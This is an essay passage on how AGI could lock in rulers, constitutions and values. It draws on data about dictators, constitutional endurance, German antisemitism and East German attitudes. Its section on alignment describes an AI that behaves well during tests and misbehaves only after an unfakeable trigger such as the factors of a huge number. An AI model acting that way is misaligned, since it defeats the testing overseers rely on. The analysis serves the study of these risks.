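*AGI and Lock-in* cites both views and leaves the size of the effect open. The views conflict less than they seem, because an average can hide a few extreme cases. If a hundred dictators gain 400 years between them, each may have gained four, or two may have gained 200 each and the others nothing. Stalin was not a typical dictator, since he ruled for 26 years and the average is 16. Even so, Caplan's estimate is bold. An 80% chance of lasting from 1953 to 2018 implies about a 0.34% chance each year that the rule ends. An average rule of 16 years implies a yearly chance of about 6%, and at that rate fewer than one dictator in fifty would last that long.

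Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that half of personalist leaders aged 65 or older who had ruled for at least twenty years died in office. If natural death accounts for about half of such a ruler's yearly risk of losing power, ending it would roughly double his expected remaining time in power. That could be disastrous for his country, but his rule would still be far from permanent.

Caplan and Sandberg are also partly addressing different questions. Sandberg estimated how long a ruler keeps power, while Caplan's examples concern what a regime does after its ruler dies. A regime usually survives a death in office, but it may behave differently afterwards. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that repression tends to ease in the five years after an autocrat leaves, especially after a long rule, even though autocracy usually continues. Caplan argues in another Econlib post that later generations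 of dictators are generally a big improvement, because stable regimes attract cautious opportunists who come to outnumber the true believers. If so, immortal rulers would prevent policy changes that now happen without a change of regime.

A more serious problem with using Sandberg's estimate for the future is that it assumes rulers still have colleagues who could remove them. Suppose Velmark's president has a 6% chance each year of losing power to other people and a 2% chance of losing it to old age. These figures are invented but close to Sandberg's averages. A machine army then cuts the first chance to 0.1%.

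| What AI removes | Yearly hazard | Average length of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8% | about 12 years |
| Ageing | 6% | about 17 years |
| Most of the danger from other people | 2.1% | about 48 years |
| Both | 0.1% | 1,000 years |

Ending ageing adds only about four years to the president's rule while he still depends on people, but more than nine centuries once he no longer does. The constant 2% understates his risk, since the risk of death from old age rises steeply. With a more realistic figure, the machine army alone would give him less than 48 years in power. So Sandberg may be right about past dictators and Caplan about future ones.

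A ruling group could also outlast its members if it found a safe way to replace them. Most autocrats avoid naming a successor because that person might gather supporters and take over early. In Egypt, Hosni Mubarak's plan to hand power to his son helped set off unrest among the elite before the 2011 revolution. In Zimbabwe, the army removed Robert Mugabe after he appeared to be arranging for his wife to succeed him. Nazarbayev did name a successor, with the result described above.

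An AI successor could share the ruler's aims without having ambitions of its own, if its training worked. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind, or training a close imitation of it, and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. His rule would be entrenched if the copies wanted what he wanted and nobody else could get into the government, whether or not the copies were Stalin himself.

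### What a permanent ruler might leave open

A country may change even if its ruler stays in power forever. Nazarbayev governed under two economic systems and several constitutions, and an immortal president could govern under many more. MacAskill accepts that a world dictatorship could in principle leave a wide range of futures open, because the dictator might later give up power or reflect at length on his values.

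MacAskill doubts that this would usually happen. Dictators tend to want to keep power. Moral progress often depends on open debate, in which people have to defend their views against objections, and a dictator can avoid hearing any. MacAskill also thinks that the people most likely to become dictators are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic, Machiavellian or psychopathic. A dictator would have even less reason to reconsider if somebody had designed the population to approve of him.

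Dictators also have reason to stay in power, at least at present, because they fear what will happen to them if they leave. Geddes and colleagues found that 69% of personalist dictators faced exile, prison or death after losing power, compared with 37% of leaders in dominant-party regimes. A guard of loyal machines might make retirement safe for a dictator, but only if it kept obeying him after he retired, which would leave him in command of an army.

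MacAskill's reasons apply better to a ruler's deeper values than to his everyday policies. A dictator who never questions his cruelty may still reorganise the economy twice in ten years because the first plan failed. Permanent rule by one person is therefore fairly good evidence that his deeper values will keep their influence, provided he doesn't change his mind, but weak evidence that the laws or the distribution of land will stay the same.

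### Term limits

Sandberg proposes term limits for leaders who don't age. A term limit would remove them on a fixed date, whereas old age now removes leaders unpredictably. Sandberg notes that leaders outside dictatorships generally leave after one or two terms, and suggests that in a world where people live very long lives, nobody should be allowed to keep the same job for more than a century. Nyrup likewise argues that democratic institutions have kept the average age of democratic leaders steady.

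Kendall-Taylor and Frantz cite research by Kristin McKie on leaders who reached the end of their final permitted term between 1975 and 2018. About a third of them tried to get round their term limits, and about half of those failed, so roughly one in six succeeded. Term limits therefore held more often than one might expect of a rule that constrains the most powerful person in the country. But these figures probably overstate the effect of the limits themselves, because many of the leaders who obeyed faced courts, parties or voters who could have stopped them anyway.

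Autocrats who escape term limits tend to stay in power for a long time. Thirteen authoritarian leaders extended their term limits between 1992 and 2009, and twelve of them stayed for at least another decade or died in office. A revolt removed the thirteenth, Tunisia's Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali, seven years after his extension. Putin reset his term count in 2020 and can legally remain president until 2036.

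A leader can also obey a term limit and keep ruling, as Putin did while Medvedev was president. Counting evasions only by who held the presidency would mean recording Russia in 2008 as a success for term limits. The better test of a term limit is whether the new president can overrule or dismiss the old one.

A term limit also needs people who will refuse orders from a president whose term has ended. Military AI trained to obey the president personally would keep obeying him after that date, while AI built to enforce the constitution might make him leave on time more reliably than judges or generals do. Neither kind of AI would affect the oligarchs in Hadshar's scenario, who hold no public office. A term limit for them would have to require whoever can change the AI systems' instructions to give up that power on a fixed date.

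## Judging whether the rules of government are entrenched

A rule of government can remain in written law long after officials stop following it. Suppose Velmark's constitution requires parliament to approve the budget, and nobody changes this clause for forty years. In the tenth year, the constitutional court rules that a budget counts as approved unless parliament rejects it within three days. In the twentieth, the president stops sending budgets to parliament. The text has lasted forty years, the original interpretation ten, and the practice of asking parliament twenty. An assessor who checked only the text would wrongly conclude that parliament still controlled public money.

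### Text, interpretation and observance

The constitution's text is the easiest of these to check, but it often leaves out important rules. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) found that only a third of the constitutions then in force specified how the country selects its legislators. Elsewhere that rule is in ordinary laws or custom, so politicians can change it without amending the constitution.

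*Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability* (Roznai, 2017) points out that interpretation can change a rule more than an amendment does. *Constitutions and Restaurants* (2010), a post on the law blog Dorf on Law, adds that people can't fully rely on a settled interpretation even if no court ever overturns it, because they know a court could. An assessor should therefore find out who makes the final decision on what a clause means, who appoints those people, and how often they have reversed themselves. If Velmark's president can replace all the judges, the court's reading of the budget clause will probably last only as long as he approves of it.

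Observance is harder to explain, because a constitution can't enforce itself. Ginsburg describes a sceptical view that a constitutional text works only to the extent that it expresses understandings that already limit power, though he thinks this may go too far. Elkins and colleagues suggest that a clear text might also help officials coordinate their resistance to a violation. If every general, judge and mayor in Velmark resists an illegal order, the president has to back down, but a general who resists alone goes to prison, so each will obey unless he expects the others to resist. A clear written rule makes that easier to expect, because everyone can see the same violation and knows that the others can see it too. If the constitution requires an election every four years, everyone can tell when one is overdue, but the president's opponents may never agree on when to act if it only requires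 elections "at reasonable intervals".

A rule that nobody important has ever wanted to break may be strong or weak, and its record can't tell us which.

### Formal and functional entrenchment

Lawyers usually look for entrenchment in the procedure for changing a rule, such as a two-thirds vote requirement. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, call this formal entrenchment. They argue that politicians can get the same result through functional entrenchment, which makes change politically difficult without any special legal barrier. Politicians can do this by strengthening their allies or weakening their opponents, by changing who belongs to the political community, or by moving decisions to a body that favours their side.

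In 2011, Wisconsin's Republican legislature severely restricted collective bargaining by public-sector unions, which generally support Democrats, and exempted the unions that had endorsed the Republican governor. Neither that law nor Social Security, the American public pension, has special protection against repeal, but Social Security created a large group of people who would fight to keep it.

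Rules of government can become entrenched in the same way as the party and the policy in those examples. Levinson and Sachs note that before the US Supreme Court required electoral districts to have equal populations, legislators from overrepresented districts resisted redrawing the boundaries. Those legislators owed their seats to the existing boundaries and could have voted to change them. Someone assessing a rule should therefore check whether the people who would have to agree to change it owe their positions to it.

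A rule can also last simply because people like it. Levinson and Sachs point out that laws against murder have lasted for that reason and that nobody would call them entrenched. By their main standard, a rule is entrenched if something stops a present majority from changing it. By a second standard they discuss, a rule is entrenched if it is harder to change than it was to create. The US Constitution may not be entrenched by that second standard, because its founders also needed large majorities to adopt it.

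The majority standard is more useful for a forecast, but it was made for democracies. In a dictatorship, the test is whether a rule would survive if the rulers turned against it. In either system, a popular rule with no protection may have a very low risk of being overturned for now, but that risk could rise quickly if opinion changed.

### How long national constitutions last

Elkins and colleagues recorded the constitutions of independent states from 1789 to 2006, excluding Britain's. They counted 792, of which 192 were still in force. The average constitution lasted 17 years. Half had ended by 18 years, about 7% lasted less than two years, and 19% lasted at least 50. *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, their later book, puts the median at 19 years.

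If the risk of ending is constant, a half-life of 18 years means that about 3.8% of surviving constitutions end each year. About 15% would then reach fifty, so the actual figure of 19% suggests that the survivors have only a modest advantage. In the data, the risk peaks at around ten years and again at around thirty-five, and constitutions don't seem to become much safer until almost fifty. Even very old ones can end, as Sweden's did when the country replaced it in 1974, after 165 years.

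The average also varies by region, from 10 years in Africa and 12 in Latin America to 32 in Western Europe. Constitutions written since the First World War have not lasted as long as earlier ones, and this remains true after Elkins and colleagues adjust for other causes. But Jones, a law lecturer at Liverpool, finds that constitution-writing has slowed markedly since 1945 in Western Europe and North America, Oceania, and Latin America and the Caribbean. Both findings could be true, since these regions exclude most of the states that became independent after 1945.

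Elkins and colleagues explain why constitutions end by considering a head of government who wants to do something the constitution forbids. He first decides whether to do it, which depends partly on whether others will resist. If he goes ahead, he can amend or reinterpret the constitution to permit it, or suspend or replace the constitution. Wars, coups and other crises make him more likely to want to break the rules, and an easy amendment procedure makes him more likely to keep the constitution when he does.

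The data fit this account fairly well. A constitution that is one standard deviation easier to amend than average has a 70% chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 13% for one that is one standard deviation harder to amend. Constitutions also last longer if courts can review whether laws comply with them. Public ratification helps them last in democracies but not in autocracies, where people can learn little from a referendum about how much support the document has.

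Elkins and colleagues expected long, detailed constitutions to end sooner than others, but they lasted slightly longer. This may be partly because many constitutions, as Versteeg and Zackin argue, rely on detail and frequent revision instead of entrenching broad principles.

The gap between 70% and 13% may overstate what a country could gain by relaxing its amendment procedure, because countries with calm politics may be more willing to adopt an easy procedure. Political scientists also still disagree about how to measure the difficulty of amendment. The US Constitution is a large exception to the pattern. *The World’s Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?*, an essay in the *California Law Review*, suggests that it may be the hardest in the world to amend, yet it has been in force since 1789. In *What Makes Constitutions Endure?*, a chapter of their 2009 book, Elkins and colleagues compare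 it to Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who lived to 122 despite smoking until she was 117 and starting again a year later.

A constitution can last a long time even if its rules are not entrenched. If Velmark makes its constitution easy to amend, the document will probably last longer, but the budget clause may not, because a president who dislikes it can change it without replacing everything else. Rules can also survive the replacement of a constitution, since a new one often keeps much of the old. Elkins and colleagues compared constitutions on 92 characteristics and found a correlation of 0.53 between a replacement and its predecessor, where 1 is a perfect match. When a constitution was amended, the correlation between the texts before and after the year of amendment was 0.98.

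Countries can also replace their constitutions without much effect on who governs. The Dominican Republic adopted 29 constitutions between 1844 and 2006, more than any other country, and Elkins and colleagues describe its government as authoritarian throughout. Colombia, by contrast, changed regime several times under a single constitution. Across all countries, about half of transitions to democracy and a third of transitions towards autocracy were followed by a new constitution within three years.

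### Clauses that nobody may amend

Some constitutions go further and forbid any amendment to certain clauses, such as those that make the country a republic. Roznai found such clauses in 17% of constitutions adopted between 1789 and 1944, 27% of those adopted between 1945 and 1988, and 53% of those adopted between 1989 and 2013. Courts in India, Turkey, Brazil, the Czech Republic and elsewhere can strike down an amendment that violates a protected principle, even if legislators followed the correct procedure.

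This seems paradoxical, because an amendment has the same legal rank as the rest of the constitution. Roznai answers that the people who make a constitution delegate a limited power to change it. Legislators can't use that power to change the constitution's basic identity, although the people themselves could still make a new constitution.

An unamendable clause is the strongest formal entrenchment possible, but it does not protect against someone who discards the whole constitution. French drafters tried to rule out any amendment to the 1791 constitution for ten years, but the monarchy it established fell in August 1792. The growing share of constitutions with unamendable clauses is therefore good evidence that drafters want permanence, but much weaker evidence that they will get it. An assessor would learn more from whether a court has ever enforced such a clause against a government that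 wanted to break it.

### Chile's 1980 constitution

Augusto Pinochet took power in Chile in a 1973 coup and introduced a new constitution in 1980. It gave the armed forces a role in supervising elected politicians. Some senators were appointed instead of elected, and a president could not freely dismiss the heads of the armed forces. Pinochet lost a referendum on staying in power in 1988 and left the presidency in March 1990, but his constitution remained in force.

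Chileans then changed much of the constitution. In 1989, before Pinochet left the presidency, voters approved 54 changes, including the removal of a ban on Marxist parties. Reforms in 2005 abolished the unelected senators and let the president dismiss military commanders. President Ricardo Lagos replaced Pinochet's signature on the text with his own.

After mass protests in Chile in 2019, 78% of voters in a 2020 referendum chose to have a new constitution written. In September 2022, 62% rejected the first draft, from a left-leaning assembly. In December 2023, about 56% rejected the second, from a right-controlled council. The amended 1980 constitution is still in force. In 2022, Congress made it easier to amend by lowering the required majority to four-sevenths.

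Entrenchment explains only part of this persistence. For years, high voting thresholds and appointed senators protected the constitution from majorities that wanted to change it. In 2022 and 2023, however, a simple majority could have replaced it. Most voters had wanted a new constitution in principle, but they rejected each draft because they preferred the old one.

Whether Chile still has Pinochet's constitution depends on how much a constitution can change and still be the same one. Roznai describes a formal theory, under which any change made through the existing procedure is an amendment, even a complete revision. Chile has therefore had one constitution since 1980 under this theory. He also describes a substantive theory, under which an amendment can't replace the fundamental political decisions behind a constitution. If military supervision of politicians was the fundamental decision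 in Chile's, the country arguably had a new constitution by 2005, but someone who thought a powerful presidency was fundamental would say that the old one survives.

The correlations that Elkins and colleagues report allow a rough estimate of when amendments add up to a replacement. If a constitution has a correlation of 0.98 with the previous year's version in each year it is amended, and the changes accumulate without cancelling out, its correlation with the original falls to 0.53 after about 31 years with amendments. It would then differ from the original as much as a typical replacement does. But this estimate weights all 92 characteristics equally, and one clause on who commands the army can matter more than fifty others.

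It is usually better to ask whether particular rules are entrenched. The limits on the president's power to dismiss commanders lasted about 15 years after Pinochet left the presidency, while other provisions have lasted more than 35.

### A constitution enforced by AGI

In an AGI-enforced constitution, machines would interpret and enforce the rules, as people did under past constitutions. *AGI and Lock-in* and MacAskill's Forethought essay describe how to build one, in steps that guard against different dangers.

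The builders start by training an AI system to understand the constitution and to want to enforce it. A written text doesn't settle questions that its writers never considered. For example, we can't ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought about a new technology. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an AI could spend a long time discussing unusual cases with the founders and store a huge amount of information about them, so that it could later predict their answers. This would address the problem of interpretation if the AI adopts the intended aim.

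They then give the system power to enforce its rulings. In MacAskill's version, the system might run the country itself, or every military and police machine might be built to obey the constitution, consult the system when the meaning is unclear, and stop anyone from building machines that don't obey. This would address the problem of observance, because nobody would need to persuade a frightened general to resist an illegal order.

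The builders also store copies of the system in many places, so that an earthquake or a bomb can't destroy them all. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate campaign could do that.

Digital error correction can solve the separate problem of small errors in the stored data. The simplest method is to keep several copies of each piece of data and use the version that most copies agree on. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the majority of three is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001%. The method fails if one event damages all the copies, so they have to be kept far apart. Finnveden and colleagues apply the same idea to computation by running each part of a calculation on several machines and passing on the most common result. If a calculation has *w* steps, the protected version needs a number of steps proportional to *w* log *w*, which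 is feasible even for very long calculations.

An AI that governs a country has to learn about new inventions and political movements, and what it learns might change its goals. Error correction can't prevent this, because it can happen even when every computer works perfectly. The builders therefore keep the original system and restart it to judge difficult cases, or to check whether its working successors still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. In *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a short summary of his essay, he adds that the ghosts' views would be decisive.

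A mind preserved from 1788 would need a long briefing before it could rule on internet surveillance, and its ruling might depend on who briefed it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting many copies of the original mind, presenting the evidence and arguments to them in different orders, and letting them discuss the case. Less-informed copies could also check whether better-informed ones have abandoned a principle that the founders never wanted broken. If the copies still can't agree, the institution could choose an option that is certainly not disastrous and avoid the troublesome argument in future. In an extreme case, it could stop philosophical or technological progress altogether.

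Majority votes among copies also protect against random changes in individual systems. If each of eleven copies has an independent 10% chance of judging a case wrongly, the majority will be wrong about 0.03% of the time. But if the original learned a mistake in training, all eleven copies will share it, and neither a vote nor restarting the original will correct it.

Finnveden and colleagues think there are solid arguments that information could be preserved and that a dominant institution could be protected from disasters and rebels, although they are unsure whether hackers could do worldwide damage where power is highly centralised. They are less certain that builders could give AI systems the intended aims and keep those aims from drifting. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but say they can't identify and rule out every possible source of drift.

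MacAskill extends the scheme to treaties between countries that don't trust each other. Each side would have to verify that all the other's military and police machines would obey the treaty, since any that inspectors missed could undermine it. This would require a much better understanding of how AI systems work internally.

### The alignment step

Alignment means giving an AI system the aims its builders intend. Finnveden and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody had solved this problem, and that people knew less about predicting and controlling advanced AI than about predicting and controlling one another. They think a solution good enough for a stable institution is likely, given enough time and investment. Builders could give an AI system fewer competing desires, such as for status or survival, than a person has, and test it in many simulated crises before giving it any power. Its aims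 needn't match the intended ones perfectly, since a system that enforces a ban on weapons of mass destruction could misjudge some unusual cases and still stop every obvious use.

Tests are much less informative if the system can recognise them, because it could behave well until it had real power. Finnveden and colleagues reply that testers at least as capable as the system would notice any clue that revealed the test. But testers can't imitate every situation. A system might wait for a signal that is easy to recognise and practically impossible to fake, such as the factors of an enormous number, and misbehave only after seeing it. Supervisors could watch the system closely whenever something so unusual appeared, or use tools to inspect its thoughts. Finnveden and colleagues think that an institution willing to make large sacrifices for transparency would more likely than not achieve a high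 degree of it, but they acknowledge significant uncertainty.

These problems are stronger evidence that such an institution can't be built soon than that it can never be built. Finnveden and colleagues assume that a dominant institution could work slowly. It wouldn't need AI much more capable than people, and it could use slow and expensive methods because it could forbid its rivals from using unaligned systems. Competing AI companies have none of these advantages, so a failure by one of them would be weak evidence of what a world government could do with more time.

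Building such a system too early would be dangerous because the other steps would preserve any mistake along with the constitution. If Velmark's system were trained to put public order above elections, every backup would do the same, and so would the restarted original. An assessor should therefore look for evidence of how the builders checked the original, and give little weight to the number of copies.

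### Fixed rules that leave rulers and policy open

An AGI-enforced constitution could block revolutions and still let voting or moral reflection change who governs and what they do. In Velmark, the machines might enforce only a few rules: elections take place every four years, officials count the votes honestly, nobody may jail opponents for arguing, and a defeated president leaves office. The government, the creed and the ownership of the coffee land could then all change, perhaps more often than they do now, because no president could use the army to prevent it.

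Whether this works depends on how the system interprets its few rules. For example, it is unclear whether "everyone may vote" includes digital minds that can copy themselves a million times before an election. If the restarted original decides, the founders are still settling an important question centuries after their deaths, but if a present majority decides, it might interpret "everyone" to exclude its opponents. A constitution meant to stay open to change therefore has to specify who may revise its interpretation as well as its text.

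Finnveden and colleagues warn that methods for preventing drift could also block changes that come from reflection and learning, which many people would want to allow. A system that avoids unsettling arguments might protect a fixed code of laws very well, but it would protect public debate badly if it also kept those arguments from citizens. To tell whether a system protects public debate or only a fixed code, an assessor could check whether people have a lawful way to persuade one another to change even the rules that the system protects.

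### The objection from later generations

Even a constitution that protects elections binds people who never agreed to it. Thomas Jefferson thought that the dead should not rule the living and that constitutions should therefore expire frequently, as Elkins recalls in an article from the University of Illinois News Bureau. Levinson and Sachs describe the practical objection that later people may be stuck with a rule that no longer suits their circumstances or values. Roznai's *Necrocracy or Democracy?* considers two further objections to unamendable clauses, that they make judges the final authority on a society's values and that they encourage revolution by closing off every legal route to change.

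The usual defence of entrenchment is that people can have good reasons to bind themselves. Levinson and Sachs mention that constitutions can protect long-term commitments from short-sighted decisions and reduce the harm done by conflict. This defence is more convincing when the people who accept the limit will also live under it. Roznai argues that an unamendable clause restricts only the legislators who hold the delegated power of amendment, and leaves the most fundamental choices to the people as a whole, who can still make a new constitution.

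Roznai's reply is much weaker once AGI enforces the constitution. When people have used their power to start again, they have often ignored the old amendment procedure, as the framers of the US Constitution did when they replaced the Articles of Confederation. Machines that enforce the old procedure would stop such a convention just as they would stop a coup. To preserve the people's power to start again, the founders of an AGI-enforced constitution would have to write it into the text and tell the machines how to recognise a genuine decision of the people.

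Finnveden and colleagues offer a different defence, that some stability may be necessary to prevent bad values from being locked in later. If no rule stops a future president from building a machine army loyal to himself, later generations may lose far more freedom than a fixed rule would have taken from them. This is a strong argument for entrenching a ban on private machine armies, but it does little to justify entrenching the voting age or the number of judges. It also depends on the founders having identified the worst danger correctly, when they might instead have protected a rule that a future dictator finds useful.

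One compromise would be to require a vote every thirty years or so on whether to keep the enforcement system. Later generations could then abolish it peacefully, without waiting for it to fail. But someone who wanted to seize power could also plan for the vote, so the system would have to stay in place until the result was known and another safeguard was ready.

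## Judging whether values are entrenched

AI systems could enforce a clause in Velmark's constitution that requires schools to teach national unity, but that wouldn't make anyone believe in national unity. To judge whether the belief will last, an assessor has to know who holds it and what they would do if nobody made them recite it.

### Whose values, and how to measure them

In Velmark, the cabinet, the population and the AI systems that run the army could each hold the creed of national unity, and any of them could drop it while the others kept it. The country's actions in the near future depend mostly on those with power. The beliefs of the powerless may matter later, because some of them or their children may end up in power.

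Researchers can survey thousands of people with the same question over decades, but surveys only record what people are willing to say. If 95% of Velmarkers endorse national unity in a country with a secret police, we learn very little. Conduct is better evidence when it requires a sacrifice, although fear and money affect conduct too. A shopkeeper who hangs out the party's flag may believe in the party or may want the police to leave him alone.

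The best evidence that values are entrenched is what people do once enforcement stops. If the police stopped checking attendance at the unity parade and most villages still held one five years later, the villagers probably want it. This evidence usually arrives too late for a forecast, but an assessor can look for places where enforcement has already lapsed, such as a remote province or a community of emigrants. Emigrants, however, may never have shared the creed.

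### Beliefs and ways of revising them

A way of revising beliefs can be permanent even if the beliefs can change. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill focuses mainly on how values persist, including values that specify how they should be revised.

Suppose two of Velmark's provinces teach national unity. The northern province also teaches that every moral question should go to open debate once a decade, while the southern one teaches that the founder's writings settle all such questions. If both methods became permanent, the north might abandon national unity within thirty years. The south would probably keep it, unless the writings were vague enough to support something else.

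One way to tell these cases apart is to list the answers a method could give, depending on what evidence and arguments turn up. If it would give the same answer regardless, following the method is no different from holding the belief. The observer in Finnveden and colleagues' definition of lock-in would therefore need separate lists for the creed and the method, and in the north only the list for the method would be short.

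### German towns after the Black Death

Values can survive many changes of ruler. *Persecution Perpetuated* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2012) examines antisemitism in the same German towns nearly six centuries apart. When the Black Death arrived in 1348, people often accused Jews of poisoning the wells. People in many towns murdered their Jewish residents, but people in others, sometimes only a few miles away, did not. Antisemitism rose across Germany again after its defeat in the First World War. Both events made violence more likely everywhere, so it probably broke out where hatred was already strongest.

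The main sample has 325 towns with Jewish communities in both periods and clear records for the plague years. Of these, 235 had a pogrom in 1348–50.

| | No pogrom in 1348–50 | Pogrom in 1348–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Towns with a pogrom in the 1920s | 1.1% | 8.2% |
| Nazi vote in May 1928 | 2.7% | 4.0% |
| Deportations per 100 Jewish residents in 1933 | 24.2 | 35.6 |
| Synagogues attacked in 1938 | 79.1% | 93.8% |

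The differences remained when Voigtländer and Voth compared towns close to each other. Jewish communities had largely disappeared from Germany by 1550 and didn't return in larger numbers until the seventeenth century, so the differences were not due to a continuous Jewish presence. In the meantime, passion plays and church sculptures kept the old accusations alive. The Bavarian town of Deggendorf celebrated its 1337 attack on the Jews every year until 1968.

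The hatred persisted less in towns with a tradition of long-distance trade and in those that grew quickly after 1750. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that low mobility helps explain the persistence elsewhere, since most of the towns were small and few outsiders moved in or married into them. This would be a reason to expect Velmark's creed to last longer in a mountain village than in the port.

The figures for the 1920s pogroms depend on very few cases. Only one of the 88 towns without a medieval pogrom had one in the 1920s, and two more such towns would have cut the ratio between the groups from about seven to about 2.4. Of the towns with a medieval pogrom, 92% had none in the 1920s, so a town's past affected the odds but was a poor predictor for any single town. The other measures make the general finding more convincing because they show the same pattern and involve more people.

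The study also shows how an observer could miss a value that people still hold. Germany's antisemitic parties had become nearly insignificant by 1914, and someone judging by that year's votes might have thought antisemitism was dying out.

### East German views of the state

In 1990, East Germany lost its rulers, its constitution and its system of state ownership. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, examined how much of its people's outlook survived. They used a large household survey that asked in 1997 and 2002 who should be responsible for the financial security of the unemployed, the sick, the elderly, families and people needing care. Possible answers ranged from "only the state" to "only private forces".

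In 1997, East Germans were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely than similar West Germans to favour the state, depending on the question. About a quarter of this gap arose because the East had become poorer and benefited from government transfers. The gap was largest among older people, who had lived under communism for longer. East Germans born in 1930 or earlier were at least 21 points more likely to favour the state than West Germans of the same age, while the difference for the youngest group was 3 to 11 points.

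By 2002, the gap had narrowed by 2.3 to 6.9 points. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that it would close 20 to 40 years after reunification if it kept narrowing at that rate. About two thirds of the change came from people changing their minds, and the rest from older people dying and younger ones reaching adulthood.

The assumption that the gap closes at a constant speed matters a great deal. If a 16-point gap shrinks by 4 points every five years, it is gone after twenty years, but if it shrinks by a quarter every five years, it is still about 5 points wide by then. The survey repeated the questions in 2017 and found that the gap had narrowed very little since 2002 on four of the five questions, so the original estimate now looks too optimistic.

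Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, object to treating East and West Germans as if chance had divided them. Many social and economic statistics already differed across the later border before the Second World War. The war and the occupying forces then affected East and West differently. A fifth of the East's population also fled to the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who fled were not typical of the rest.

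Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln anticipated part of this objection. They report that average incomes in the two areas were almost identical before the war, and that in the 1898 elections the West, if anything, leaned more towards state intervention. They also argue that the gap can't have existed only because people who distrusted the state had left, since individual East Germans moved towards Western views after 1990. That shift is a good reason to think that living under a system changes people's opinions. But we can't tell from it how much of the gap in 1997 was due to communism, so the objection still makes the numbers less reliable.

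If the objection is right and part of the gap is older than East Germany, the study is weaker evidence that rulers can instil values that outlast them. But it is stronger evidence that values can survive changes of ruler, because that part of the gap would have lasted through both the Nazi and communist governments.

### Designing the next generation

Parents, schools and festivals pass values on imperfectly, and young people often disagree with their elders. MacAskill argues in his Forethought essay that this could end after AGI, when designers could choose the preferences of AI systems and people might eventually be able to choose those of their biological children.

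Values installed in this way could easily outlive the ruler who chose them. Suppose the government designs most new citizens to want national unity for its own sake. If the president dies and his party collapses, these citizens will still want unity. They will choose leaders who agree with them and, if they also want their successors to share this value, will design the next generation to do so.

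The size of the effect depends on how reliably each generation copies the last. If a value has a 10% chance of disappearing with each generation, its half-life is between six and seven generations. If careful design cuts the chance to 0.1%, the half-life is about 693 generations.

The president himself might gain less than he expected, because citizens who care about national unity might remove him if he endangered it. He could instead have them designed to be loyal to him personally, but then it is unclear what they would want after his death.

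MacAskill points out that a ruler who knows for certain that his citizens will never rebel doesn't need to watch or control them. Such a dictatorship could do without informers and prisons. All the measures described above would also fail there. Citizens would endorse the government in an anonymous survey and make sacrifices for it, and there would be no enforcement whose removal could change their behaviour. An assessor would have to ask who chose the citizens' preferences, and whether anyone could still bring up a child to think differently.

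Certainty is hard to reach, however. If one in a million designed citizens did not share the creed, a country of 100 million would have a hundred dissidents, and some of them might work in the factory that designs the others. A ruler who took this risk seriously would keep his secret police long after they seemed unnecessary.

The same thing could happen without a dictator. MacAskill recalls the physicist Max Planck's view that science advances when older scientists die and a new generation takes over. If moral progress works similarly, it may depend on raising new people without pushing them too hard towards existing views. A democracy in which all parents chose children who shared their morals could lose that source of change without anyone planning it.

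### People who change their own minds for good

People might also fix their own values. MacAskill imagines a religious zealot who makes himself permanently certain that his religion is true, and a political extremist who proves his loyalty by making his support for the party irrevocable. Ordinary people might face strong social pressure to do something similar, such as making themselves unable to sympathize with a view their community detests.

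The technology would be easiest to use on digital minds, whose beliefs and preferences are stored in code or in the numbers that make up a neural network. It might eventually also work on human brains. Today, someone who wants to strengthen his faith can choose devout friends and avoid books that attack it, but he may still lose it.

A change in values can also last because it removes the motive to undo it. Someone who gives himself the wish to obey a particular teacher, and the wish to keep that wish, will have no reason to reverse either, even if the procedure is easy to reverse. The order of changes may matter for the same reason. A Velmarker who first makes herself more curious might later decide against making herself more loyal, but if she starts with loyalty, she may never want to become more curious.

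Someone could also use this way of fixing traits to make her willingness to hear objections permanent, which would entrench a method while leaving her beliefs open to change. MacAskill is most concerned about people who alter themselves and will also hold power for an extremely long time. An immortal president who became permanently certain of the creed might determine Velmark's future, whereas one villager who did the same would have little effect on it.

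### Feedback between people and language models

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, suggest that current AI could entrench beliefs without anyone intending it. Developers train language models on what people write and prefer. People then adopt some of the views in the models' output, and developers train new models on the result. Each side treats the other's views as independent evidence, although those views partly repeat its own.

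Their mathematical model has one AI system and N − 1 people, who all estimate the same unknown quantity. The people keep getting new observations, each with some random error. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂, where a weight of 1 means trusting another's belief as much as one's own. When a belief travels from the people to the AI and back, its weight is multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

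If this number is below 1, the echo fades and everyone's estimate approaches the truth as new observations accumulate. If it is above 1, the echo grows exponentially while new observations accumulate only steadily, so the group becomes ever more confident in roughly what it believed at the start. With one AI and 100 people, values only slightly above 0.1 for both weights are enough to push the number above 1.

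The proof shows that above the threshold the group never reaches exactly the right answer, but the answer it settles on might be close. If 100 people make independent errors, their average is typically only a tenth as far off as one person's estimate. The danger is greater if the first users share a mistake that later evidence would have corrected. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that AI models can learn from sources other than people, and that people check facts. Their mathematical model is also harder to apply to moral questions, where there may be no true quantity to observe.

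They then ran a simulation in which a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, played 100 people and the authority they consulted. The authority knew only a summary of what the 100 believed. The four topics were contested claims from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for young people. Over 200 rounds, opinions on all four moved close to one end of the scale. But the same model played everybody, with instructions on how far to trust the authority, and no new evidence arrived. The simulation shows that the feedback loop can produce agreement among copies of one model, which may be much easier than producing it among people.

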